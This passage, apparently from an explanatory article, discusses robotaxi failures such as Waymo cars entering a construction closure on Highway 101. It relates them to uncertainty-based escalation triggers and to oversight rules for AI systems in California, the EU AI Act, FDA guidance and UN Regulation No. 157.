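Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistake. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet for a software update. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) explains that the recall also covers intersections where police direct traffic by hand.

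If the three cars drove into the closure without requesting help, they made the same kind of error as a classifier whose prediction set contains a single, wrong label. No trigger based on their own uncertainty would have stopped them, and each new car would have repeated the error. Preventing this requires better perception or a separate detector for unusual scenes. If the cars did request help, a person sent them in, and the remedy is better-trained staff. To find out which happened, investigators need a record of every request and its answer, which Waymo says it keeps.

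Three cars that enter the same closure count as three errors but reveal only one fault. Similarly, repeated frames from one drive add little to a calibration set. An operator has to test in many different construction zones to measure the error rate in them.

### What the law requires

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The rules let local officials order cars out of an area electronically and require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Waymo's hotline took far longer than that during the outage. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules also set training standards for remote staff and expand the reporting of immobilized vehicles.

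The 30-second limit applies to calls from firefighters and police, not to questions from the cars, so a company could meet it and still leave cars waiting at intersections. After the outage, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings argued that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). San Francisco's transport agency asks for emergency plans that grow with fleet size and for joint exercises to test them. An exercise could include a surge of requests, which would reveal any staff shortage before a real disaster.

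In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also be aware of the danger of automation bias. Article 14 covers most diagnostic AI but not cars, which have their own approval rules.

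Article 14 doesn't prescribe a trigger. A hospital could use prediction sets to support oversight, because a set with two diagnoses shows the doctor that the prediction is uncertain. But the singleton rule alone would be a poor way to comply, because nobody looks at the singletons and so nobody could override a wrong one. A hospital would need at least a way to inspect the automatic decisions and switch the system off. These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The act as passed in 2024 applies them from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028.

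Kladny and colleagues note that medical machine-learning software counts as a medical device in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI-enabled devices to report performance with confidence intervals and for relevant groups of patients. These intervals show how precisely a study has measured a product's average accuracy. They can be very narrow even when the product's prediction for an individual patient is uncertain, and a prediction set expresses this second kind of uncertainty. For a product with a set-size trigger, the equivalent evidence would be a confidence interval for the singleton error in each group, along with the review rate.

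For cars with a driver, UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that steer and brake on motorways while the driver does something else. When the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over, and it must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts slowing to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request and with braking of at most 4 metres per second squared. For a foreseeable limit, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

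At 108 km/h, a car that drives on for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate needs about 413 metres to stop. A set-size trigger might meet this requirement for a long stretch of roadworks that the car can recognize from far away. But a pedestrian at that distance would be only four pixels tall in the image from the earlier example's camera. For hazards that appear this late, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.
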